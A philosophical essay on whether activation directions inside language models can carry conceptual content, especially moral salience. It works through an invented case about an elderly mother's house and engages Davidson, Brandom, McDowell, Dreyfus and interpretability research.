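# Whether non-linguistic internal states of AI models can have conceptual content

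## Activations, content and concepts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It does this through many rounds of arithmetic, whose intermediate results are long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what these numbers do, have found that patterns among them track many kinds of things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the length of a line of text, and desperation. Some patterns may also track what matters morally in a situation, even when no word for it appears in the text.

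Such a pattern might be a concept the model is using, or a simpler kind of representation, like those many philosophers ascribe to infants, animals and early vision. Or it might represent nothing and only push the output in one direction. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to learn a model's values from its internal states, because grasping a consideration differs from having a reflex that happens to produce decent replies.

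### From text to activations

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. At this point the list for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or loans. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, with 30 or fewer in some models and 80 or more in others, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a nearby "mud" or "fish" moves "bank" towards the riverside reading. A second component then works on each token's list separately, combining what the heads brought in and adding associated facts. After the last layer, the model converts the list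 at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. It typically contains several thousand numbers. A list of that kind is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is a fixed line in that space. Every activation lies some way along every direction. If h is the activation and v is a vector of length one pointing along the direction, the distance is their dot product:

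h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode many of the properties they track as directions in activation space, with one direction for each property. Beckmann and Queloz caution that the value along a direction may reflect how loud or heavy something is if the property is loudness or weight, but for a bridge it can only reflect how strongly the text evokes the bridge. A model also apparently stores more directions than its space has dimensions, so the directions overlap and a high value along one slightly affects the values along others.

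Researchers find directions in several ways. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of stories, one showing a concept such as honesty and the other showing its opposite. They then subtracted the average activation on the opposite stories from the average on the concept stories. The resulting directions picked out their concepts in chat dialogues and web text across six models. Other researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations, or a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation into a few recurring directions without a preset list of properties.

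Reading a direction shows that the information is there. The model may make no use of it. An intervention changes the activation and checks what changes downstream. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the commonest kind as

h′ = h + αv

where α sets how hard to push and in which sense. Subtracting (h · v)v instead removes the direction from the activation altogether. Researchers at Anthropic once forced the Golden Gate Bridge direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the model then answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge.

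### An invented case

The following case and the activation direction in it are invented. A man asks a language model to write a cheerful note telling his elderly mother that she moves out next week. He mentions that she has signed her house over to him. The request doesn't contain words like "trust" or "betray".

As the model processes the request, the activation in a middle layer moves far along a certain direction. It also does so for text about an apprentice who shows his drawings to his master before they agree on a price, only for the master to file for the patent, and for text about a woman who gives up her job to follow her partner abroad, where he rents a flat just for himself. It moves little along that direction for ordinary evictions, gifts and sad letters. No single English word covers the set. "Exploitation" is too broad, and "betrayal" suggests a promise, which nobody made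 in some of the cases. The model's reply to the man is careful. It offers a draft without the cheerfulness and asks whether his mother knows and where she will live. When experimenters remove the direction, the model writes the jolly note and asks no questions. Adding the direction during an unrelated request makes the reply to that request more careful too.

### Content and its vehicle

On the minimal definition in Crane's *The nonconceptual content of experience*, a state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way, and so has a condition under which it represents the world correctly. The state that does the representing is called the vehicle, as ink is the vehicle of a written sentence. In a model, the vehicle is a pattern of numbers, and the content is what the pattern represents. Two models could represent the same content with very different numbers.

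For the sake of argument, Crane counts even a tree's rings as representations, since seventy rings carry the information that the tree is seventy years old. Most theorists also require that a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example of a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the state represented whatever causes it, its content would be "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The usual solution is to say that the state represents what evolution or learning gave it the function of picking out, so it is in error when a bee triggers it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that engineers generally call any useful internal encoding a representation, without having to explain what fixes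 its content. That usage is harmless unless someone draws conclusions from it about what a model grasps.

Suppose that, in the house case, the mother proposed the move herself and has a flat by the sea waiting for her. The activation is then in error if the direction represents one person taking advantage of another's dependence, but accurate if it represents only that the text mentions an old person, a deed and a removal.

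### Conceptual and nonconceptual content

Crane observes that a child and a physicist who look at a cathode ray tube from the same spot see, in one sense, the same thing, though only the physicist has the concept of a cathode ray tube. Believing that the object is a cathode ray tube requires that concept, but vision may represent its shape and position without any concepts.

Content is conceptual if a subject can have it in mind only by exercising the concepts used to specify it, and nonconceptual if a subject can have it in mind without possessing those concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) sets out a principle that nearly everyone accepts for beliefs: a description of what someone believes should use only concepts that the believer has. John McDowell and others extend this principle to perception because they think every part of how a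 person takes in the world depends on that person's concepts. Defenders of nonconceptual content deny this.

A subject can have a concept without exercising it. A vision scientist has the concept of a zero-crossing, a technical notion from the theory of how the eye and brain find edges, and her own visual system may well compute zero-crossings, but she does not see by applying the concept. *Concept Possession Isn’t Good Enough* therefore argues that facts about which concepts a subject has cannot easily settle what kind of content a state has, whereas facts about which concepts the subject must exercise can. The distinction matters for language models because a model may write a competent essay on the exploitation of elderly parents while the direction in the house case relies on mechanisms unrelated to those that produced the essay.

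The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Richard Heck with distinguishing a claim about states from a claim about contents. The first claim is that a subject can be in a given state without having the concepts that describe what the state represents. The second is that what the state represents differs in kind from what a belief represents. One can accept the first and reject the second. Robert Stalnaker, for instance, treats all content as a set of possible ways the world could be, so any differences between belief and perception must be differences between states.

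José Luis Bermúdez doubts that the claim about states and the claim about content can be kept separate. He asks why, if a belief and a perception have the same kind of content, only the belief should require concepts. Josefa Toribio argues that a description of content must be faithful to how the creature takes in the world, which depends on its capacities, so a creature without concepts cannot have states with conceptual content. Others have replied in defence of the distinction. The dispute matters for AI models because experiments on what a model can and cannot do bear on the claim about states, but a conclusion about the kind of content also requires an argument like Bermúdez's or Toribio's.

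### Four senses of "non-linguistic"

People who call an internal state non-linguistic may mean any of four things:

- The state lacks sentence form: it has no parts that work as subject and predicate.
- No existing word names what it represents.
- The model cannot report it.
- The model did not acquire it from language.

Whether a state is linguistic in form, whether it has a name, and whether the model can report it vary independently. A direction that represents the Golden Gate Bridge is not a sentence, but it has a name. A state may also have a name even though the model can't report it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that models can report only a small part of what they process. They identify that part with the Jacobian lens, a method that interprets an activation as the words it makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. In its basic form, the lens covers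 only words that are single tokens. A state that the lens misses may therefore have a two-word name, or a description that the model could give in a full sentence.

| State | No sentence form | No existing word | Not reportable | Not from language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence that the model writes out | no | no | no | no |
| Golden Gate Bridge direction, model trained on text and images | yes | no | probably no | partly |
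| Running count of characters in a line | yes | no single word, but an easy phrase | possibly | no |
| House-case direction, model trained on text alone | yes | yes | open | no |

If "non-linguistic" means "not learned from text", almost nothing inside a text-trained model is non-linguistic. A state can also be non-linguistic in the sense that there is no word for it, but that doesn't show that it owes nothing to language.

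### Moral salience

A feature of a situation is morally salient to someone when it stands out as calling for a certain response. Practical salience extends this to action in general, as when a driver notices ice on the road. Someone to whom the mother's dependence is salient sees it as bearing on what to write to her, rather than just knowing about it as they might know her postcode.

An attention head can give a token a large weight while doing very little, so a large weight alone does not show that the model is noticing the token. A head compares the current token with earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and copies information in proportion to the weights. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that in a typical prompt to the model Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to a marker for the beginning of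 the text, which has no meaning of interest. They argue that a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. In the smaller model Gemma 7B, they examined a head that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker, from which it copies almost nothing.

Statistical prominence is closer, but it also differs. Beckmann and Queloz sometimes use "salient" for how strongly an input brings a property forward for predicting the next token. In the man's request, the cheerful tone could easily be the most salient property in this sense, since it shapes nearly every word of the note he wants. The mother's dependence could be much less salient and still be what calls for care.

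### Rival descriptions of the same state

The direction in the house case might represent someone exploiting another person's trust, or vulnerability in general, whoever causes it. It might represent a clash of tone between a cheerful note and the dreadful news in it, which would make it a matter of manners. It could represent the likelihood of a complaint or a lawsuit, or a resemblance to requests that earned low ratings in training. It could also be a loose bundle of cue words, or something closer to an instruction, "go carefully", that doesn't describe the mother or her son.

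Real findings have the same ambiguity. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" to test whether the components that affect the answer respond to moral content, to judgments by any norm, or to the word "morally". Across 14 models, the attention heads that a first search had marked as moral mattered about as much for prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Their share of the effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other normative pairs when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. The sparse autoencoder features responded mostly to the word. The models carried information about which standard was at stake, but removing it weakened the moral verdicts by only a few per cent. The obvious label for a direction, including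 the flattering one in the house case, is therefore a hypothesis.

Even with the label settled, philosophers would disagree about how to classify the state. On one view, only those who can speak and answer for what they say have concepts, so the direction by itself is not a concept. *Evolutionarily primitive social entities* (Kaufmann 2026) traces the strong form of this view to Donald Davidson's claim that thought depends on language. On another view, a subject can be aware of the mother's dependence under a concept before having words for it, as long as the subject could later find them. Those who identify concepts with abilities to recombine would ask whether the model can apply the same element to new people and new situations, and would not require language. Defenders of nonconceptual content would say that the state represents something about the mother's situation, and can misrepresent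 it, without involving a concept.

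## The view that concepts require language and reasons

On the strictest view, a creature has concepts only if it speaks a language and can treat what it says as something that might be wrong or need a reason. Defenders grant that animals and machines can reliably tell things apart, sometimes better than people can, but deny that telling red things from green ones amounts to having the concept of red.

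### Belief and the possibility of error

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued for the view in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and again in "Rational Animals". Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, picks out as his strongest argument the one that links thought to language through the concept of belief. With the intermediate steps written out, it runs:

1. To have a concept is to be able to use it in judgments, which can be true or false, and a creature that makes judgments has beliefs.
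2. A creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief. It must understand that it could take something to be true that is false.
3. To understand that, it must grasp that how things are does not depend on what it thinks.
4. Only creatures that communicate with one another in language can grasp that.
5. So only language users have concepts.

The link between belief and error is central to the argument. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines someone who believes that there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and is surprised to find none. To be surprised, he has to recognise a difference between what he thought and what is the case. An earthworm that eats poison recognises no such difference. The poison was a stimulus that made it eat. The worm did not take the poison for food, though an onlooker may call it a mistake. Davidson adds that if telling the edible from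 the inedible were enough for having those concepts, sunflowers would have the concepts of day and night.

The step to language needs more support. A creature on its own can only check one sensory stimulation against another, which Davidson compares to asking a second messenger whether the first was truthful. It is also unclear what its states would be about, since the causes of a sensation include the distant object, the surface of the skin and events in the brain. Davidson's solution is a triangle of two creatures and a world they share. Each responds to the same object and to the other's responses, so the object is the cause their responses have in common, and when they disagree, one of them can be wrong. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces this demand to the constraints on a radical interpreter, someone who works out a stranger's language from scratch. But the triangle doesn't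 obviously require words, since two wolves that hunt together also respond to the same deer and to each other.

### What the parrot cannot do

Another argument for the strict view starts from what people do with claims. In *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, Sellars observes that having the concept of green involves knowing in which circumstances to look at an object to find out its colour, so having even a concept this simple involves having others.

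Robert Brandom, who built a theory of meaning on Sellars's work, illustrates the point with a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any human observer, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's coloured". A person who has the concept knows how to make these inferences, even if she could never state the rules. In Brandom's account of Sellars, observational knowledge requires both a reliable response, which people share with parrots and artefacts, and a grasp of what that response commits the observer to.

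In Brandom's account, commitment is a kind of responsibility. Someone who applies a concept becomes responsible for drawing the consequences of the judgment, finding reasons for it and rejecting whatever is incompatible with it. Suppose a neighbour says that the son in the house case is exploiting his mother. She has committed herself to the claim that he is taking something he shouldn't. She can't also hold that the mother freely planned the whole thing, and anyone may ask her how she knows. Brandom (2014) traces this idea to Kant, who held that judgments differ from what merely natural creatures do because people are responsible for their judgments.

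### A direction compared with the parrot

The direction in the house case reliably picks out one kind of situation. So far that is the parrot's achievement, with subtler subject matter.

The direction also affects what the model writes, which not every readable direction does. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused*, studied how language models change their moral verdicts when someone describes the same event differently. In a model trained only to predict text, they could read the moral framing off the activations, but it had no causal effect on the model's judgment. In the version further trained to follow instructions, the same representation did affect the judgment, and its alignment with the judgment was 8.4 times as large at the same layer. The framing in the first model falls short even of the parrot's response, which at least produces an utterance. In the tuned model the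 framing affects the verdict, but it need not be a reason for the verdict, just as a judge's hunger may affect her sentence without being a reason for it.

Experiments can partly test whether a state has the right connections. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya report that in some models, a sentence's moral value influences the representation of its grammaticality more than it should by human norms. Removing the activation vector associated with morality corrected this. Someone who thought a sentence was bad grammar because it described a cruel act would have misunderstood what follows from "bad grammar". By Brandom's standard, then, the result counts against those models' grasp of at least one kind of "good".

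Better connections would still not turn a direction into a concept. Davidson allows that information, ends and strategies can be "represented in the system" even when the system itself can't be said to have them. An element of a program may represent something to its designer but nothing to the machine, and researchers who label a direction are in much the same position as the designer. On this view, a pattern of nerve cells isn't a concept either, since it is the person who has concepts. That no single direction qualifies therefore does little to distinguish models from people, and the harder question is whether a model as a whole can have concepts.

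### The model as a whole

In 1990, Davidson argued that a computer that lists the Tuesday flight from Turin to London doesn't know when the flight leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. In his view, having one belief requires having a great many related ones. Current language models can answer questions about all of these things and thousands of others, so they come much closer to meeting this condition than the machines he had in mind.

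Language models do worse on Davidson's requirement of a history. He argues that a computer that has never encountered a dog can't mean dog by "dog", even if someone's knowledge of dogs contributed to its creation. This applies to a model that has only read about dogs. He also thought that an interpreter could find out what a machine means only by watching it respond to things they can both observe, which a typed conversation doesn't allow. But Davidson saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not think, and a model that learned by dealing with objects and people would come closer to meeting his conditions than one that only reads.

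On Brandom's account, whether a model has concepts depends largely on whether it can be answerable for what it says. A good model can sensibly say what follows from "he exploited her", and it will usually withdraw the charge when told that the mother planned the move. The parrot can do neither. But being bound by a claim requires more. A user may argue a model out of an error, but the correction lasts only as long as the conversation, so the next user may get the same error. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's terms to models that assert more than they are entitled to. Readers use the overstated claim as a premise, and nobody later holds its source to account. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes models as producing candidate moves, with people then deciding what standing those moves have.

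*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that bears on whether a model's reasons are connected to its conduct. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. When they then read its activations with the Jacobian lens, they found words such as "ethical" and "honest", and removing those representations largely undid the improvement. What this model would say about its principles and what it does therefore seem to share a mechanism, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would treat a principle as a reason to give up something else it had claimed.

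### Whether the outputs mean anything

All this assumes that a model makes claims. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that it doesn't. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which would mean that her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant. They extend the point to pronouns, to words like "tall" and finally to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to countless languages and the speaker's intention determines which one she is using. They argue that models lack such intentions, so nothing determines what their words mean.

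Other philosophers reply that a model could defer to the community whose words it learned, as people do when they use the name "Aristotle" without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that deference passes on another speaker's intention. If Sita repeats an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which kind of bat was meant, her report means what the first speaker meant. They accept that readers can still learn true things from a model's outputs.

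Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, defends the opposite conclusion. He argues that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without the layered intentions that Paul Grice's theory of meaning requires, and that maps and diagrams have content without having intentions. When a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, the sentence licenses the inference that Paris is in France and rules out Lyon as the capital, and the model adjusts when users challenge it. Leighton concludes that models take part in inferential practice and are sensitive to its norms. He does not claim that they own those norms, which would mean treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account.

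Leighton has the stronger case about the outputs, because people reason from them and correct them much as they do with any other text. But the comparison with maps doesn't show that a model has concepts, since a map can be accurate and useful without having any. As Davidson had already pointed out, someone reading English sentences on a screen may be right to take them as meaningful but wrong to think that the machine means anything by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument can't settle what a model's internal states are, because it starts from the premise that those states don't include the required intentions. They support that premise partly by claiming that models learn from text alone, which is no longer true of many models.

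### Animals and infants

Infants sort objects by kind before they can talk, and many animals behave as if they draw conclusions. The philosopher Norman Malcolm describes a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog misses the turn and barks up the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak.

Roskies argues that evidence of this general kind defeats Davidson's argument, because no single sense of "concept of belief" makes all the premises true. In developmental psychology, the phrase usually means understanding that a person can hold a false belief. Most children pass the standard test of this only at around four, when they can say where someone will look for a toy that another person has moved without her knowledge. Yet a three-year-old who says that her shoes are under the bed surely believes it. If the phrase means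 only some sense that the world is independent of oneself, it is doubtful that having the concept requires speech. Roskies concludes that each consistent reading makes some premise false, and that switching senses midway makes the argument invalid. She does mention unpublished work in which the psychologist Susan Carey questions how to interpret some of the evidence.

Some of the evidence is weak. Roskies points out that animals often forage in nearly optimal ways, but Davidson can reply that a hummingbird feeds on the right flowers because evolution programmed it to. Davidson also claims that descriptions of animals' thoughts lack the sensitivity to wording found in descriptions of human thoughts. A girl may believe that she has handed over a letter without believing that she has handed over tax correspondence, even if the letter is from the tax office. Crary (2012), in *Dogs and Concepts*,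 argues that descriptions of dogs' thoughts are sensitive in this way too. Her dog may believe that he is walking down a street, but it would be false to say he believes the street bears a president's name, even if the sign says "JFK". This example shows that some descriptions of the dog's thoughts are wrong. To show that others are right, she relies on close accounts of life with dogs, such as George Pitcher's story of a house-trained dog that objected to a canine visitor by urinating on the rug next to his owner's chair. She proposes a notion of concept flexible enough for such animals, whose rational development she considers partial.

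Some defenders of the strict view accept that young children lack concepts. Richard Rorty wrote that concepts, awareness and inference all "descend on the shoulders of the bright child somewhere around the age of four". Davidson is more moderate. He allows a continuum of cases, sees little point in deciding exactly where thought begins, and presents his narrow use of "concept" as partly a choice of terminology. The objection from animals is most persuasive here, because something must distinguish the dog at the oak from a sunflower, and the strict view has few terms for describing that difference.

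If the argument about the dog succeeds, it shows that concepts do not require words. But it gives only limited support to the claim that language models have concepts, because it relies on the dog's varied interactions with cats, streets and visitors. A model trained on text has no such interactions, despite its vast command of words.

### The house case on the strict view

On this view, the direction in the house case is not a concept of exploitation or of anything else. It separates the mother's situation from ordinary evictions and helps cause a careful reply, but a well-trained reflex could do the same. If the mother proposed the move herself, the activation is wrong only in the way the earthworm was wrong about the poison. The lack of an English word also counts against it, because nobody has yet made a claim with such a word, so nobody has had to say what would follow from the claim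 or what would refute it.

The model's reply is a better candidate for conceptual content. It includes questions about whether the mother knows and where she will live, which someone who understood what could defeat a charge of exploitation would ask. If the son answers that the move was her idea, and the model then withdraws its caution and explains why, it has done something the parrot cannot. Brandom would still need to know whether anyone can hold the model to what it said, and Davidson would need to know how it has interacted with mothers and houses. If the answers are good enough, the model has the concept, and the direction is part of the mechanism that underlies it, as nerve cells are in a solicitor who notices possible exploitation.

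## The view that moral salience can be conceptual before it is put into words

A solicitor who reads the son's request may sense that something is wrong a minute before she can say that the problem is the house. Davidson and Brandom would look for her concepts in what she then says and defends. John McDowell, a philosopher who draws on both Davidson and Sellars, thinks what she noticed already involved concepts. He agrees that only creatures with a language have concepts, but holds that they use them in seeing and acting as well as in talking, even when they say nothing to themselves.

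### What a kind person notices

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, begins with a kind person, who behaves kindly whenever a situation calls for it. Unlike a lioness defending her cubs, she doesn't act blindly. Her reason for acting is that the situation calls for kindness, so she has to be aware that it does. McDowell describes this awareness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and compares it to perception.

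McDowell's kind person need not think of her act as kind, or even have the concept of kindness. She may think of it only as "the thing to do", as she also thinks of acts that other people would call brave or fair. A more articulate observer can sort her acts by virtue. So it is less of a problem on this view than on the strict view that English has no word for what the direction in the house case responds to. But McDowell says only that she need not name the virtue. She can presumably still say what she noticed, for instance that her friend was upset.

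McDowell also denies that kindness could be a separate detector of other people's feelings. Sometimes one person has a right to an action that will upset another, and someone who responds only to the upset will do the wrong thing. A kind person also has to notice rights and tell when they matter more. Since any consideration can turn up alongside any other, McDowell concludes that the virtues are one complex sensitivity. A direction that responds to one kind of betrayal could at most be part of that sensitivity. McDowell's conclusion also makes the overlap that Liga, Yu and Magnini found between moral judgments and judgments of prudence and manners look less damaging, though it hardly explains why the same attention heads mattered for taste and evidence.

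Salience matters when a person cares about several things at once. Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. She wants to go to the party but also cares about her friend, so either the party or her friend's trouble could move her to act. If she goes to her friend, McDowell explains her action in two stages. First, her whole conception of how to live brings one of the facts she knows to the foreground, here that her friend is in trouble. That fact then engages her concern for her friend. She need not have reasoned any of this out beforehand.

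For a fully virtuous person, the salient fact silences competing reasons instead of outweighing them. When a brave person has to face a danger, the danger gives them no reason at all to run away. Someone who does the brave thing but has to overcome an urge to run shows only what Aristotle called continence. The size of the danger still matters beforehand, because it helps determine whether courage requires facing it.

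### Why rules do not capture it

McDowell thinks that even if virtue is a kind of knowledge, no reasonably adult moral outlook can be written down as a set of principles from which each judgment follows, given the facts of the case. However carefully someone drew up the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

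If no rule governs moral judgments, it is unclear what makes a new one consistent with earlier ones. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has been taught to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote before was compatible with this, and so was his assurance that he was adding 2 each time. So a rule we imagine inside a pupil's head can't justify our confidence that he will go on correctly. Following Stanley Cavell, McDowell says that people go on in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. If even arithmetic depends on this, he argues, moral judgment can depend on it and still be a use of concepts.

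Researchers who label a direction face a similar problem. A direction might respond to betrayals of trust in a thousand test stories and then depart from this pattern on a new kind of story. Unlike Wittgenstein's teacher, the researchers can inspect the mechanism and compute its response to any input. McDowell accepts that knowledge of a physical mechanism can support predictions of behaviour. But he imagines a man who correctly writes 1002 and 1004 while feeling that habit has taken over from his reason. Being able to predict a response therefore doesn't settle whether the response is an exercise of understanding.

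### Shapelessness and the pattern reply

A related claim is that evaluative concepts are "shapeless". In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2013) defines a moral concept as shapeless if the actions it correctly applies to have no natural feature in common. A cruel act may be a slap, a joke, a long silence or even a present, and these may have nothing in common that one could state without words like "cruel". In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell argued that an outsider who couldn't appreciate a community's concerns might therefore be unable to predict how its members would apply an evaluative word to new cases.

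Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that people learn moral words from a limited number of cases. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn a word such as "wrong" from examples and then apply it to new cases, with a good deal of agreement.
2. They apply it in response to descriptive information about those cases.
3. If the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, learners would have nothing to project to new cases.
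4. So wrong acts have a descriptive pattern in common, even if nobody can state it.

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) illustrates the second step with someone whose moral judgment changes as she learns new descriptive facts. She judges an action wrong when she learns that it broke a promise, then right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when she finds out that many more people died as a result.

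Tsu finds no compelling argument here against shapelessness and considers it tenable. McDowell had already offered an explanation of how people learn without a formula. On his account, a teacher shows a pupil a few cases and talks about why a particular action is the thing to do in each. Because the two share a human nature and ways of living, this can change which similarities the pupil notices. Her success would be harder to explain if she had to work out an unstated formula from so little teaching, because she would need to make a lucky guess.

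Neural networks suggest that both sides could be partly right. A trained network classifies new cases by arithmetic on its inputs, and one could specify that arithmetic completely without moral words. If a network matched good human judges on every kind of case, including new kinds, Jackson, Pettit and Smith would be right about the pattern they predict. But writing that pattern down might take billions of numbers, and nobody could live by it, so McDowell's claim that no usable code captures moral judgment would still stand.

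However, shapelessness is hard to test with a language model. The model learns from text in which people have already called things cruel and chosen which details to mention, so it may find a pattern in how people write about cruelty even if cruel acts themselves share none. Failing to find a simple rule for what activates a direction would also prove little, since a direction that responded to a bundle of unrelated cue words would lack one too.

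### Content that nobody has articulated

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell held that a person's experience has the same kind of content as a judgment, so that she sees that things are a certain way. Critics, especially Charles Travis, led him to revise this view. Browning (2019), who criticises the revised account, describes it in *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition* as distinguishing "intuitional" content, which belongs to perceptual experience and isn't propositional, from the "discursive" content of judgments.

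McDowell sets out the view that experience can be conceptual before it is put into words in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008). His example is someone who sees a bird and recognises it as a cardinal. Her experience presents the bird with its colour, shape and posture, and the judgment that it is a cardinal is a further step. She may have no expression for some aspect of what she sees, such as the exact way the bird holds its tail, but she could single that aspect out, name it and use the name in judgments. McDowell calls her experience conceptual because its content is already in a form that allows this, whether or not she ever does it. He had earlier made a similar point about fine differences of colour, which people can express with the phrase "that shade".

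Defenders of nonconceptual content can accept much of this. They too think that people see more than they have words for and can later find words for some of it. But they dispute whether being able to find the words later tells us anything about the experience before then. McDowell thinks it does, because he can't see how experience could otherwise give someone a reason for a belief rather than merely cause it.

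For an experience to have conceptual content, the person having it must be able to take up that content in her own thinking. It is not enough that somebody could describe the experience. A doctor can describe the acidity of a patient's stomach, but that doesn't give the stomach conceptual content. McDowell holds that people gain this ability by growing up into a language and its practice of giving reasons, and he calls the result "second nature". Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, traces the idea to Aristotle's account of moral education. On this account, people are not born good, and drill alone won't make them good. As a child practises good actions, she gradually becomes able to say that they are good and why, and comes to want to do them.

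Schuringa points out that McDowell uses "second nature" both for practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronēsis*) and for the ethical outlook of a particular culture. Practical wisdom stays the same across these outlooks, which vary and compete. A language model can write as a Stoic in one conversation and as a Victorian magistrate in the next. This shows that it knows many outlooks, but not that any of them is second nature to it or that it has the judgment to apply one well.

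### Whether skill leaves concepts behind

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of early artificial intelligence, attacked McDowell's view in a 2005 address called "Overcoming the Myth of the Mental". Both thought that a practically wise person responds directly to a situation without consulting rules. Dreyfus concluded that such responses don't involve concepts at all, and that experts no longer use the rules and concepts they needed as beginners.

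One of Dreyfus's main examples was fast chess. He and his brother Stuart had the international master Julio Kaplan add numbers, presented at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still held his own against a strong opponent. Another example was the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who could make difficult throws when he had no time to think but often threw wildly when he did. Dreyfus thought that if concepts guided Knoblauch's skill, paying attention to what he was doing should not have ruined it.

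McDowell replied that Dreyfus wrongly pictured concepts as working only when a person steps back to reflect. Knoblauch's trouble shows that monitoring a skill can disrupt it, but the skill may still have involved concepts while it worked. A player throwing to first base knows that he is throwing to first base and could say so if asked. Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, quotes McDowell's explanation that a person acting rationally is "realizing a concept" in her action, and a dog is not. The person's action falls within what she can reason about.

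Dreyfus had a good reply to the argument that experts are using concepts because they could give their reasons if asked. An expert asked for her reasons may recall the rules she learned as a beginner, even though they no longer guide her. Her answer would then show that she has the relevant concepts, but not that she used them. The earlier example of the vision scientist involved the same distinction between possessing and exercising a concept.

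Nagase avoids this problem by looking at how people acquire and maintain a skill rather than at each performance. In his account, a capacity is conceptual if its owner can improve it by actively using connections among the features of a situation. A chess player in a five-second game may not think that a knight move would be good if the queen weren't covering the square, but she can study her mistake afterwards and see the next position differently. Nagase adds that capacities can be conceptual in degrees and that some animals have them too. This goes further than McDowell, but it makes his view easier to apply to systems other than adult humans. It also answers Dreyfus better than McDowell's own appeal to what the player could say, because a player whose analysis changes her later play has done more than recite old rules.

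### An earlier debate about neural networks

Philosophers were discussing moral perception in neural networks in the 1990s, when the networks were tiny. Paul Churchland argued that moral knowledge consists mainly of learned prototypes. As a network trains, its space of possible activations divides into regions organised around typical examples, and it classifies a new case by which region the case falls in. He thought children similarly learn typical cases of lying or unfair sharing and come to see new situations as resembling them. In his view, the rules people state are rough summaries that leave out most of this knowledge.

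Churchland's prototypes thus offer a mechanism for something like McDowell's uncodifiability. They might explain how someone recognises a wrong on her own, and they don't require her to have language. Andy Clark replied that Churchland had underrated what words do for morality. People with different experience have to settle problems together, and they can't inspect one another's prototypes. "You gave your word" may be a poor summary of what the speaker knows about promises, but it can direct a listener to a feature of the case that she had missed. Clark therefore explains better than Churchland why it matters that people can talk about wrongs. McDowell similarly observes that when a dispute ends in "Don't you see?", a skilful description can sometimes bring the other person to see the case differently, although it proves nothing.

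Marcello Guarini tested part of the idea in a 2006 paper, "Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases". He trained small networks to classify simple descriptions of killing and letting die as morally acceptable or unacceptable, and then gave them new descriptions. He concluded that a system could classify some cases without consulting explicit moral principles, but that principles better explain how people revise their classifications. Networks this small could show only that such classification is possible. Guarini had also chosen the few facts in each description, so he had already done much of the selecting that McDowell attributes to the perception of salience. In the house case, by contrast, the model has to find the mother's dependence in a message about the tone of a note.

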